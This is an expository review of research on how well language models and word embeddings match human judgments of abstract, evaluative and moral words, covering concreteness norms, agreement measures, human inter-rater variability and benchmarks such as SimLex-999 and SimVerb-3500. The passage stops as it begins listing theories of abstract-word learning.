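# Do language models agree with people about abstract, emotional and moral words as well as they do about objects?

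## What are abstract and evaluative words, and how is agreement with a model measured?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies to users. Psychologists and computer scientists compare them with people by checking whether both treat the same words as similar, as pleasant, or as names for things one can touch. Agreement is best documented for words for objects, such as "dog" and "hammer", and some optimism about AI is based on it. But instructions to an AI system depend on words of a different kind, such as "harm" and "fair", and a model that agrees with people about objects may not handle these words as people do.

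### Concreteness

Researchers usually distinguish words like "hammer" from words like "fair" by concreteness, the degree to which people say they can experience what a word stands for through the senses. Abstract words, such as "justice", are those people rate low on this scale. One of the most influential sets of English ratings comes from Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. In 2013 they recruited more than 4,000 US residents online and gave them lists of about 300 words. Raters scored each word from 1 (abstract, known through language) to 5 (concrete, known through experience), or marked it as unknown. The instructions included a rough test: one can explain "couch" by pointing at a couch and "jump" by jumping, but "justice" only by using other words. About 25 people rated each word, and the average of their scores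 is its concreteness. The resulting norms (a published table of average human ratings) cover 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions.

"Carrot" has the highest possible average concreteness rating, 5.0, while "sailing" has 4.17, "atom" 3.34, "religion" 1.71, "equality" 1.41 and "hope" 1.19. Some of the ratings look odd. "Loving" has 1.73, far below "sailing", although, as Brysbaert and colleagues remark, many more people have probably loved than sailed. "Deafening" has 1.41, the same as "equality". The instructions mentioned all five senses and bodily action, but raters seem to have thought mostly of sight and touch. Words tended to be rated more concrete the more strongly other raters had experienced what they refer to by sight (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) or touch (0.41), and somewhat less concrete the more strongly they had experienced it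 by hearing (−0.26). In practice, a low score means roughly that people cannot see or touch what the word refers to.

An average near the middle of the scale can hide disagreement. If half the raters give a word 1 and half give it 5, the average is 3, a score that nobody chose. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, plotted all 14,592 nouns in the norms and found only a handful that raters agreed in placing near 3. Raters may split on "deed", for example, because some think of a property document and others of a heroic act. Pollock then checked the word lists of twelve published experiments. In all twelve, raters on average disagreed widely about the words in the "abstract" condition. Any effect that a study attributes to abstract words may therefore be due to ambiguity.

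Putting a word in a sentence removes some of its ambiguity. In *CONcreTEXT norms*, Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (2023) had people rate the concreteness of words inside sentences. Their example is "field", whose concreteness differs between a research field, a magnetic field and a wheat field. Ratings in context still correlated highly with ratings of the same words alone, so the older norms, which rate words alone, remain usable for most purposes. "Fair" needs more caution, though, because it can also mean an event with rides and stalls.

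### Abstract, general, evaluative

People also call a category "abstract" when it is broad, as "animal" is broader than "dog" and "dog" broader than "beagle", and this common meaning is often confused with the other. According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, cognitive scientists usually use "abstraction" to mean detachment from perception, while computer scientists tend to mean detachment from specific instances. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, treats the two as separate scales, because "justice" can be narrowed to "restorative justice" without becoming any easier to perceive.

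In *Specificity ratings for English data*, Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024) asked people to pick the most specific and most generic word in sets of four, drawn from about a thousand words. Specificity and concreteness correlated at 0.55, so more specific words tend to be more concrete, but there are many exceptions. "Body" is generic but very concrete, and "neurotic" is specific but abstract. Sorting beagles under dogs and dogs under animals therefore shows that a model can handle levels of specificity, but not that it can handle abstract words like "justice".

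Concreteness also varies with word class. Strik Lievers, Bolognesi and Winter (2021), in *The linguistic dimensions of concrete and abstract concepts*, sorted the Brysbaert norms by word class and found an average rating of 3.59 for nouns, 2.95 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives. Word class accounted for 26% of the variation in the ratings, so most of the variation is within classes. For example, "wet" is a fairly concrete adjective and "optimism" is an abstract noun. Montefinese and colleagues found no reliable difference between nouns and verbs, but they had drawn their nouns from across the concreteness range, so their nouns do not represent English nouns in general. Comparing nouns with verbs is therefore a poor substitute for comparing concrete words with abstract ones. Verbs also differ from nouns in grammar, and a model may do worse on them for that reason.

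Words also differ in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant people rate them. According to *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary on which 52 researchers voted, abstract words tend to evoke more feeling than concrete ones. The tendency has exceptions. Marina Bedny, one of the 52, objected that number words and "if" are abstract but evoke little feeling in most people. "Tornado" and "gangrene" are concrete, yet people rate them near the unpleasant end of the valence scale in the data of Ravelli and colleagues.

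Evaluative words, such as "cruel" and "loyalty", are a narrower group, used to judge something good or bad. "Gangrene" has a very low valence but is not evaluative, because it names a disease without condemning anyone. Many evaluative words are adjectives, and *Dutch sensory modality norms* reports a proposal by the linguist Bodo Winter that adjectives generally have less sensory and more evaluative content than nouns. A list of moral words will therefore often differ from a list of objects in concreteness, word class and valence, so any of these could explain a gap in agreement between the two lists.

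Abstract words also differ from one another. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (*Consensus Paper*, 2023) argue that concepts of emotion, number, time, social life and mental states draw on different kinds of experience, and that a single scale from concrete to abstract hides these differences. For instance, bodily feeling matters more for emotion concepts, while sensory and motor experience matters more for concepts of quantity and space. A model's agreement with people about "month" and "quantity" is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them about "mercy".

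### From words to numbers

Comparing a model with people requires numbers from both. The numbers from models of the 2010s were word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that stands for a word. A program learns the list from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words from similar contexts have similar lists. Reilly and colleagues point out that no single number in the list corresponds to anything like colour or disgust.

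The standard measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the lists when one draws them as arrows. Take three invented embeddings of three numbers each:

- justice: (1, 2, 2)
- fairness: (2, 2, 1)
- banana: (2, −2, 1)

To calculate the cosine similarity of two words, we multiply their lists position by position, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the two arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for all three words here.

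- justice and fairness: (1×2 + 2×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- justice and banana: (1×2 + 2×(−2) + 2×1) / (3×3) = 0/9 = 0

A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles, and the words count as unrelated. The cosine depends on the space used to measure it. In an example from Reilly and colleagues, knives and guns are far apart as kitchen tools but close together as weapons.

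A large language model also turns words into lists of numbers, but its internal list for a word changes with the surrounding text. Researchers can extract these lists and compute cosines as before. They can also ask the model for its ratings or choices, which is impossible with an embedding. They give it the same instructions as the human raters and average its answers over several runs. These answers may depend on the wording of the request and need not match the similarities between the internal lists, so it matters which method a study used.

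### Four ways to measure agreement

The oldest method is the pairwise similarity rating. People score how similar two words are, say from 0 to 10, and researchers compare the average scores with the model's cosine similarities or with ratings the model gives. Because cosines and ten-point scores are on different scales, researchers usually compare how the word pairs rank on each. Here is an invented example with four pairs.

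| Pair | People's average | Model's cosine | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| justice–fairness | 9 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| justice–law | 7 | 0.55 | 2 | 3 |
| justice–mercy | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |
| justice–banana | 1 | 0.00 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference between the two ranks for each pair, squares it and adds up the squares, which gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. With *n* pairs the correlation is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), here 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. (Pearson's correlation, the other common choice, uses the values themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line.) Whether 0.8 is a good score depends on the human ceiling, the agreement expected between two independent groups of people on the same task.

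A similarity rating doesn't show why the rater chose it. One person may rate "justice" and "judge" as similar because the two go together, while another may rate them as dissimilar because one is an ideal and the other a person. Agreement also depends on which pairs are tested. A hundred words make 4,950 pairs, and most studies use only a fraction of the possible pairs. If many of the chosen pairs are clearly unrelated, like "justice" and "banana", a model can easily match people's ratings.

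In the odd-one-out task, people see three words and pick the one least like the other two. They have no scale to interpret, and the third word supplies a context. With "justice", "mercy" and "banana", the choice is obvious. With "justice", "mercy" and "revenge", one person may drop "revenge" because it is bad, while another may drop "mercy" because justice and revenge both repay a wrong. Over many triplets, the similarity of two words is the share of cases in which people kept them together. The researcher puts these similarities in a table with one entry for every pair of words, builds a second table from the model's choices or cosines, and correlates the two entry by entry. This comparison, called representational similarity analysis, works even if the two systems have nothing in common except the list of words.

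Representational similarity analysis compares only the distances between words, so it can show that a model separates "kind" from "cruel" but not which of them the model treats as good. Suppose people place "kind" at 2, "fair" at 1 and "cruel" at −2 on a line from bad to good. The distances are 1 between "kind" and "fair", 3 between "fair" and "cruel", and 4 between "kind" and "cruel". If a model reverses every sign, "cruel" lies at the good end, but the distances are unchanged and the model still gets a perfect score. Pairwise ratings have the same limitation.

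One way to measure agreement is to have people and a model rate the same words on named dimensions, such as valence or concreteness, and then correlate the two sets of scores across words. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* provides such ratings from 3,500 people for 39,707 concepts. Its eleven dimensions cover six kinds of perception, including sensations from inside the body, and five parts of the body used to act. The researcher chooses the dimensions, which is a weakness of this method. Gary Lupyan and Evelina Fedorenko, in a dissent printed in the glossary by Reilly and colleagues, object that such dimensions are often somewhat ad hoc and may build in mistaken theories of how people organise concepts. A short list of dimensions also fails to separate some words that people easily tell apart. "Loyalty" and "honesty" are both abstract and pleasant, so a model could match people's ratings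 on those two scales without distinguishing the words.

In property generation, participants list whatever comes to mind for a word, such as "has wings" and "can fly" for "bird", and more often situations, feelings or associations for "justice". Researchers count how many people gave each property, which turns each word into a list of numbers. They then compute cosines between these lists or compare the kinds of property that people and models produce. Participants can name aspects of meaning that no researcher thought to ask about, which researchers would otherwise have to infer from patterns in similarity ratings or odd-one-out choices. However, the method favours whatever is easy to put into words, and Reilly and colleagues note that people find the task harder for abstract nouns, verbs and adjectives than for concrete nouns. Researchers must also decide whether properties such as "treats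 everyone equally" and "has no favourites" count as one or two, and such decisions come up constantly for abstract words.

None of these methods requires people or models to apply the word to a case. A model could rate "harm" as unpleasant, place it next to "injury", list "someone suffers" among its properties, and still call an act harmless when most people would call it harmful.

### Abstract words and abstract dimensions

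When people rate words on named dimensions, "abstract" can describe either the word or the dimension, and the two are easy to confuse. Valence is an abstract dimension because nobody can see or touch pleasantness, but people can also rate concrete words on it.

| | Sensory dimension | Abstract dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete word | How strongly does one smell a "flower"? | How pleasant is "flower"? |
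| Abstract word | How strongly does one hear "justice"? | How pleasant is "justice"? |

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using sources that included the Glasgow Norms, a set of ratings from 829 people. "Without grounding" means that the models had learned from text, without sensory experience. The models agreed with people more closely on features such as valence than on features tied to the senses and movement. This finding compares the columns of the table above. It doesn't show whether models handle abstract words better than concrete ones, which is a comparison between rows. Testing that requires splitting the word list by concreteness and calculating the agreement for each part. The correlation for valence can be high across thousands of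 words but low among the few hundred most abstract, if there are enough other words to keep the overall correlation high.

If a model matches people's similarity ratings for pairs of abstract nouns, it has done well on abstract words, but this doesn't show that it would rate their valence (how good or bad they are) as people do. For "harm" and "fair", it matters both whether the model rates the first as bad and the second as good, and whether it distinguishes them from words with similar meanings, "harm" from "offence" and "fair" from "equal".

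## How far do people agree with one another about abstract words?

People don't fully agree about what words mean, so a model can't always match a human consensus. If two groups of people draw the line between "fair" and "equal" differently, a model that disagrees with one group may agree with the other. A model's low score on abstract words is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far people agree with one another about the same words. Some psychologists expect people to agree less about abstract words than about words for objects, because two people can look at the same hammer but can't look at justice. The evidence is mixed.

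### Ratings and brain scans

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 words. These were Chinese nouns for physical objects, social and emotional concepts, and logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect", according to Concepticon's online catalogue entry *Concept list Wang 2021 90*. Participants rated how the words related in meaning, and the researchers recorded the pattern of brain activity each word evoked. The more abstract the word was, the more people differed on both measures.

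Agreement about concrete words was far from perfect too. Lupyan, Piantadosi, Bi and colleagues summarize several experiments in *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?* They note that when two people sort concrete words such as animal names by similarity, their results rarely correlate above 0.5. In other tasks, such as choosing among definitions, people also generally agreed more on concrete words than on abstract ones.

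Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for brain activity in a conference abstract, *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*. In three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 people, participants lay in a scanner and rated how familiar nouns were, 806 nouns in all. The researchers calculated how consistent the pattern of activity for each noun was from person to person, then correlated this with the noun's concreteness in the Brysbaert norms. In the default mode network, a group of brain regions active in remembering and in thinking about other people, the correlations were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38, meaning that people's brains responded more alike to abstract nouns than to concrete ones. The result held after controlling for word frequency, word length, the age at which people learn each word and other variables.

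The findings may conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. Wang and Bi's ratings depend on how people relate words to one another. Mazurchuk and colleagues analysed each noun separately, so "justice" can show high agreement if it activates the same regions in everyone, even if "mercy" activates them in just the same way. They also scored each word by how strongly it involves sight, sound and handling, minus how strongly it involves social life and feeling. A brain map based on this score was almost the same as the map based on concreteness (a correlation of 0.91). This makes it plausible that people share the general kind of experience that abstract nouns call up but differ in how they tell one abstract noun from another. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Bi found more disagreement in brain activity as well as in ratings.

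How much disagreement a study finds about abstract words can also depend on which brain region it measures. In *Dependence on Linguistic and Sensory Experience Predicts Individual Differences of Word Representation*, Song, Wang and Cai (2024) scanned people's brains to study how they represent 90 words, chosen to depend to different degrees on language and on the senses. Representations of words that depend more on language varied more between people in sensory areas, while those of words that depend more on the senses varied more in language areas.

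People's ratings are more relevant than their brain activity for judging a model's ratings, and not all rating studies support Wang and Bi. Raters for SimLex-999, a list of word pairs scored for similarity, agreed with one another more on the abstract pairs than on the concrete ones. When people list the properties of words instead, they can agree as much about abstract words as about concrete ones.

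### Unstable answers or different meanings?

Two people may give different answers about "justice" because they mean different things by it, or because neither has a settled answer. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test the same person more than once. Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, did this with brain scans of 45 people who had each listened to four recorded stories, 7 to 14 minutes long. They took the most concrete 30% and the most abstract 30% of the nouns in each story, 187 of each in total, and estimated one pattern of brain activity for each set. They compared each person's pattern in one story with that person's patterns in the other stories, and with other people's patterns.

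The concrete patterns were more stable and more personal. Botch and Finn measured how much more similar a person's patterns were to their own across stories than to other people's. This difference was reliably larger for concrete nouns in 72 of 200 brain regions and for abstract nouns in none. From the concrete pattern, they could pick the right person out of 45 about 14% of the time, compared with 6.4% from the abstract pattern and 2.2% by guessing. Patterns for abstract nouns differed between people, but they also differed within one person from story to story, an instability Wang and Bi had not tested for. Botch and Finn conclude that people vary on abstract words more because the responses are generally unstable than because each person has a private meaning.

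The four stories used different words, so some of this instability may simply be the difference between an "idea" in one story and a "plan" in another. Botch and Finn partly dealt with the problem by grouping nouns with similar meanings, and the concrete groups were still more stable. The three main studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Wang and Bi | Mazurchuk and colleagues | Botch and Finn |
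|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 44, 44 and 23 | 45 |
| Words | 90 Chinese nouns | 806 nouns | 374 nouns within stories |
| Task | Rating how words relate; brain scan | Rating familiarity during a brain scan | Listening to stories during a brain scan |
| What they compared | Relations between words; activity for each word | Activity for each word | Activity for all concrete or all abstract nouns together |
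| People more alike on | Concrete words | Abstract words | Concrete words |

Some disagreement persists when people are asked again, even about animals, so instability does not account for all of it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. They asked each question twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time. A statistical model then sorted people into groups, allowing for this much inconsistency within each group. With up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each of ten animals and 9 to 19 for each of ten US politicians. Two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance, depending on the politician.

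Marti and colleagues also report 50% agreement between people, with a range from 33% to 62%, and interpret this as how often two people choose the same answer. That can't be exactly right, because if a share *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half, let alone as low as 33%. The groups are better evidence, but they are not separate dictionary senses, and more questions would probably have split people into more groups. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that people still share something (*People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*).

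None of these words is abstract, but in a follow-up experiment Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether various adjectives, some of them evaluative, applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are "graceful". They agreed that Donald Trump is rich but split over whether he is "interesting". The answers don't show whether people disagreed about seals or about what "graceful" means. Participants in the first experiment were mostly unaware of such splits, and tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them even when hardly anyone did.

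Some steady disagreement comes from general habits of thought. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) asked people, for example, whether a train is more like a motorcycle (also a vehicle) or a platform (found in the same place). People who preferred the shared category for animals tended to prefer it for artefacts too (a correlation of 0.33 among 80 people). These differences also matter outside rating tasks, because pairs of people with different preferences succeeded less often in a communication game.

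People can also agree about a word's general meaning and still disagree about which cases it covers. Duan and Lupyan describe an older study of the survey question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Just over half of respondents counted a cigarette after a single puff, while 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished. Across 37 concepts in such questions, only 51% of respondents accepted the majority interpretation. Presumably these people would still have agreed that "smoking" is close in meaning to "tobacco", so high agreement on similarity ratings doesn't guarantee high agreement on when a word applies.

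Emotion words show a similar pattern. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and then had 684 others rate the results. Raters disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous. But their ratings of how "happy" a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, so people still disagreed about how strongly the word applied even when the example was clear.

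### Other languages, other writers

The studies so far mostly compare people who share a language. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, using word embeddings trained on each language's Wikipedia. For a word such as "beautiful", they took its 100 closest neighbours in English, translated them into French, and measured how well their closeness to "beautiful" correlated with their translations' closeness to "beau". They then did the same from French to English and averaged the two correlations. Two sets of English embeddings, trained on different texts, scored 0.53 on average, which is a rough ceiling for the score between two languages.

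Words for numbers, times and relatives matched best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "water" 0.28 and "feather" only 0.12. A word's concreteness was not significantly related to its score. Thompson and colleagues suggest that number and kinship words match well because they belong to tightly organised systems. For example, "five" and "ten" are related to each other in the same way as their Spanish equivalents, because both languages count in tens. An abstract word can therefore have a very stable meaning if it belongs to such a system, as "week" does but "mercy" does not.

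Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, did find an advantage for concrete words. They divided a large vocabulary into ten groups by concreteness and compared the distances between words across 35 languages. The more concrete the group, the more closely the languages matched (a correlation of 0.82 on Wikipedia). The correlation was similar (0.78) in English essays by learners with those native languages, which avoids the problem of translation. Both correlations are across ten group averages, so they don't show that concreteness predicts much about any single word. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to their larger, random sample of words and their use of all distances, whereas Thompson and colleagues used only the 100 nearest neighbours. Near neighbours are the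 more relevant test for telling "fair" from "equal", and the advantage of concrete words is less certain on that test.

Word use also varies within one language. Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, built separate embeddings for 500 users of the online forum Reddit, using between 3.8 and 32.3 million words written by each user. Meanings differed considerably from user to user, and concreteness explained part of the variation. However, embeddings reflect what people write about as well as what they mean. A user who follows court cases and one who follows football will write "penalty" in different contexts, but each may know exactly what the other means.

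### How reliable is an average?

Models are usually compared with the average of many raters, and an average can be reliable even when individuals agree poorly. Suppose that each person's ratings consist of a part that everyone shares and a part that is that person's own, and that the total variation is 1. If two people's ratings correlate at *r* on average, the shared part accounts for *r* of the variation and the individual part for 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* people leaves the shared part as it is, but the individual parts partly cancel out, and their variation shrinks to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the shared part's proportion of what remains, which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

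reliability = *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

If 50 raters have an average pairwise correlation of 0.67, the reliability of their mean rating is 50 × 0.67 / (1 + 49 × 0.67) = 33.5 / 33.83, or 0.99. For 20 raters with an average correlation of only 0.20, it is 20 × 0.20 / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 / 4.8, or 0.83. These reliabilities are also the human ceilings for groups of those sizes.

A single person would do much worse: the expected correlation between one new rater and the average of the 20 is the square root of 0.20 × 0.83, or 0.41. A model that scores 0.60 on this task is therefore well below the ceiling but closer to the average than a typical person is. Claims that a model agrees with people "better than people do" often rest on comparing it with individuals rather than with the ceiling.

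Unreliable averages also lower a model's score, because no model can predict the noise in them. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the people's averages × reliability of the model's scores)

An embedding gives the same similarity every time, so its reliability is 1. A large language model whose answers vary has a lower reliability, which researchers can estimate by running it repeatedly. Suppose an embedding correlates with people's average ratings at 0.80 for concrete words and 0.73 for abstract words, and the reliability of those averages is 0.99 and 0.83. Correcting for reliability gives 0.80 / √0.99 = 0.80 for concrete words and 0.73 / √0.83 = 0.80 for abstract words, so noise in the human ratings would explain the whole gap. Studies need to report reliability separately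 for concrete and abstract words to allow this check, because one figure for the whole list could hide the difference.

### What an average can hide

An average rating can be reliable even when people disagree. In an invented example, 100 people from two equal groups with different values rate how good four things are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Word | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
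| kindness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| cruelty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| obedience | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| rebellion | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Ratings correlate perfectly between two people from the same group and at 0 between two people from different groups. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.5, and with 100 raters the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.99. This figure is correct in the sense that another 100 people from the same two groups would produce nearly the same average ratings, including the averages of 3, a rating that nobody gave.

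A model that rates both "obedience" and "rebellion" at 3 correlates perfectly with the averages, although its ratings of those words match neither group's, while a model that matches group A's ratings on every word correlates at only 0.71. The correction for attenuation barely changes these results, because it divides by the square root of 0.99. The averages also depend on whom the researchers recruit. If 80 of the 100 raters came from group A, "obedience" would average 4.2, which would suggest that most people consider it good but wouldn't show the minority's view.

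Banks and colleagues similarly criticize published norms because researchers have tended to assume that individual differences cancel out in the average, and that the average response of young adults holds for everyone. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) argue more generally that psychologists who want to explain how individuals think should explain individuals' responses, because an average may describe no one. Relying on averages probably does little harm for a word like "hammer", but when a word's meaning is politically or morally disputed, researchers may need to know how groups differ.

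One alternative is to compare people directly. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) turns each person's written associations with a word into an embedding, then averages the distances between all pairs of people. A word that divides people gets a low score for sharedness, however many people take part. A low score could mean either two firm camps or 100 people with vague ideas, so Durstewitz also tests whether the distances follow differences in age or other traits. The same method could show whether judges understand "justice" or "punishment" differently from the public. If they do, a model's agreement with each group is more informative than its agreement with their average.

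## Do word embeddings match people less well on abstract words and verbs, and why?

The evidence that word embeddings match people less well is much stronger for verbs than for abstract words in general. Embeddings were the first models that researchers could compare with people on thousands of words at once. By the early 2010s, the best embeddings agreed with people's average ratings about as well as two raters agreed with each other, but the word lists consisted mostly of concrete nouns. The claim that embeddings do worse on abstract words and verbs comes from later, more varied lists.

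### SimLex-999

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built the *SimLex-999* list to measure similarity alone. In the most popular earlier list, raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10 because the two go together, although one is a drink and the other a solid object. The earlier lists also neglected abstract words, which are very common. By one set of ratings, 72% of the different nouns and verbs in a large collection of British English are more abstract than "war".

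SimLex-999 contains 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. Hill and colleagues took 900 of them from an experiment in which people wrote down the first word that a cue brought to mind, and made the other 99 by pairing words at random. Within each word class, half the pairs begin with a concrete word and half with an abstract one, so concreteness is largely independent of word class. The researchers asked 500 US residents to rate how similar the words in each pair were, with about 50 people rating each pair. They explained similarity through synonyms such as "cup" and "mug", and warned raters that "car" and "tyre" are related but not similar. On a scale from 0 to 10, "attention" and "awareness" averaged 8.73, while "smart" and "dumb" averaged 0.60.

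Two people's ratings correlated at 0.67 on average. In *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*, De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021) report correlations of 0.70 for abstract pairs and 0.61 for concrete ones. Raters agreed most on adjectives. Hill and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because many of the adjective pairs lie on a single scale, such as from "freezing" to "hot".

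Hill and colleagues use 0.67 as the ceiling for models, which is too low for a comparison with average ratings. After they excluded careless raters, every pair still had at least 36, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average ratings have a reliability of about 0.99 for abstract pairs and 0.98 for concrete ones. If a model scores differently on the two kinds of pair, noise in the human ratings can therefore explain almost none of the difference.

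Hill and colleagues tested two kinds of model. Counting models record how often each word occurs near each of 2,000 common words, and some compress these counts into a shorter list. Neural embeddings learn their numbers by predicting which words occur together. The models' correlations with people ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, all far below the ceiling. Every model they tested by word class did best on adjectives, even though adjectives are on average the least concrete class. The strongest neural embedding, word2vec, did better than the counting models on adjectives, nouns and verbs, but worse on the most concrete quarter of the pairs. Hill and colleagues conclude that neural embeddings are better suited to abstract words and counting models to concrete ones.

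That conclusion is about which model does better, not whether a given embedding does worse on abstract pairs than on concrete ones. Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) report scores at different levels of abstractness for GloVe, a popular embedding trained on web text. It correlated with people at 0.43 on the most abstract quarter of SimLex-999, 0.42 on both middle quarters and 0.40 on the most concrete quarter. Its scores varied far more by word class, from 0.62 for adjectives to 0.43 for nouns and 0.20 for verbs.

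GloVe therefore shows no drop on abstract pairs in this list. The flat scores could still mask a drop within one word class, because the most abstract quarter may contain many adjectives, on which GloVe does well, and many verbs, on which it does badly. But De Deyne and colleagues found a similar result with word2vec, which scored 0.43 on 336 abstract pairs from SimLex-999 and 0.45 on all 913 pairs they could test.

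### Verbs

SimLex-999 has only 222 verb pairs, too few to show which verbs embeddings handle poorly. For *SimVerb-3500*, Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) therefore collected similarity ratings for 3,500 pairs made from 827 verbs. They gave 843 people the SimLex instructions and collected at least ten ratings for each pair. The average rating was 9.79 out of 10 for "reply" and "respond", 2.32 for "walk" and "crawl", and 0.17 for "stay" and "leave".

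Two raters' scores for how similar verbs are correlated at 0.84 on average, but the best embedding learned from text alone reached only 0.36. People therefore agree closely on verb similarity, and the embeddings of the time mostly did not capture this agreement. Gerz and colleagues also tested embeddings that other researchers had adjusted with curated resources, such as a database of paraphrases. The best of these reached 0.63.

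| Word list | Two raters | Best embedding from text alone | Best embedding with added resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, all pairs | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| SimLex-999, verbs | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The size of the gap depends on which verbs are in the list. The embedding that scored best on the SimLex verbs (0.54 in the version Gerz and colleagues ran) scored only 0.33 on SimVerb-3500. The number of pairs does not explain the drop, because the embedding averaged 0.34 on random sets of 222 SimVerb pairs. Gerz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of verbs in their list.

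Abstractness doesn't seem to be the main reason why verbs are hard. If it were, embeddings should do worse on verbs for states of mind than on verbs for movement, which one can see. Gerz and colleagues scored three text-only embeddings on both groups, and all three did better on the psychological verbs:

| Embedding | Verbs of psychological state | Verbs of motion |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, trained on nearby words | 0.31 | 0.17 |
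| word2vec, trained on grammatically linked words | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Embedding trained on patterns such as "X and Y" | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The result doesn't hold for every model. The best embedding with added resources did slightly better on motion verbs (0.61 against 0.58). The word2vec model of De Deyne and colleagues did slightly worse on 1,466 abstract verb pairs (0.28) than on all 2,926 verb pairs they could test (0.33). But these differences are small compared with the gap of almost 0.5 between text-only embeddings and human raters.

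A better-supported cause is that many verbs have several senses. Gerz and colleagues counted each verb's senses in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Embeddings trained only on text matched people's ratings less well once verbs had more than about five senses, while embeddings that also used other resources did not decline until about ten. The embeddings also did worse on rare verbs. People's ratings of a pair varied about equally, however rare the verbs were and however many senses they had.

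Verbs also depend on other words in a way that most nouns do not. People can picture a dog by itself, but throwing requires a thrower and something thrown. Hill and colleagues found that embeddings of verbs and adjectives improved when the program learned from a shorter stretch of text around each word, while embeddings of nouns did not clearly improve. They suggest that the nearest words are more likely to be grammatically linked to the verb, for example as its subject or object.

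### When the abstract words are mostly verbs

Pooling several lists gives more abstract pairs, but it also brings back the problem that SimLex-999 had largely avoided. Shahmohammadi and colleagues combined six lists into 10,657 pairs, of which 8,936 had concreteness ratings for both words. They rescaled all human scores from 0 to 1 and divided the pairs into four bands by concreteness. GloVe generally did better on the more concrete bands, which looks like good evidence that embeddings do worse on abstract words.

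However, most pairs at the abstract end came from SimVerb-3500, and most at the concrete end came from MEN, which is made up of words that people had used to label images. Shahmohammadi and colleagues point out this imbalance. GloVe scored 0.28 on the whole of SimVerb-3500 and 0.81 on the whole of MEN, so the pooled result can't show whether it does badly on abstract words or on verbs. The two are easier to separate in SimLex-999, where the results suggest that verbs are the problem.

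Raters for the pooled lists also answered different questions. MEN measures how related two words are, while SimVerb-3500 measures only how similar they are, and embeddings capture relatedness better than similarity. For example, "clothes" and "closet" score 1.96 out of 10 in SimLex-999 but 8.00 in an older list that doesn't distinguish similarity from relatedness. An embedding that puts the two words close together will therefore match the older list but not SimLex-999. Rescaling both lists to the same range doesn't remove this difference.

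### Three explanations

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people learn and store abstract words, and *Semantic Neighborhood Effects for Abstract versus Concrete Words* (Danguecan and Buchanan, 2016) lists six theories. Most are meant to explain how fast people recognise words or how well they remember them, but several also have implications for models that learn only from text.

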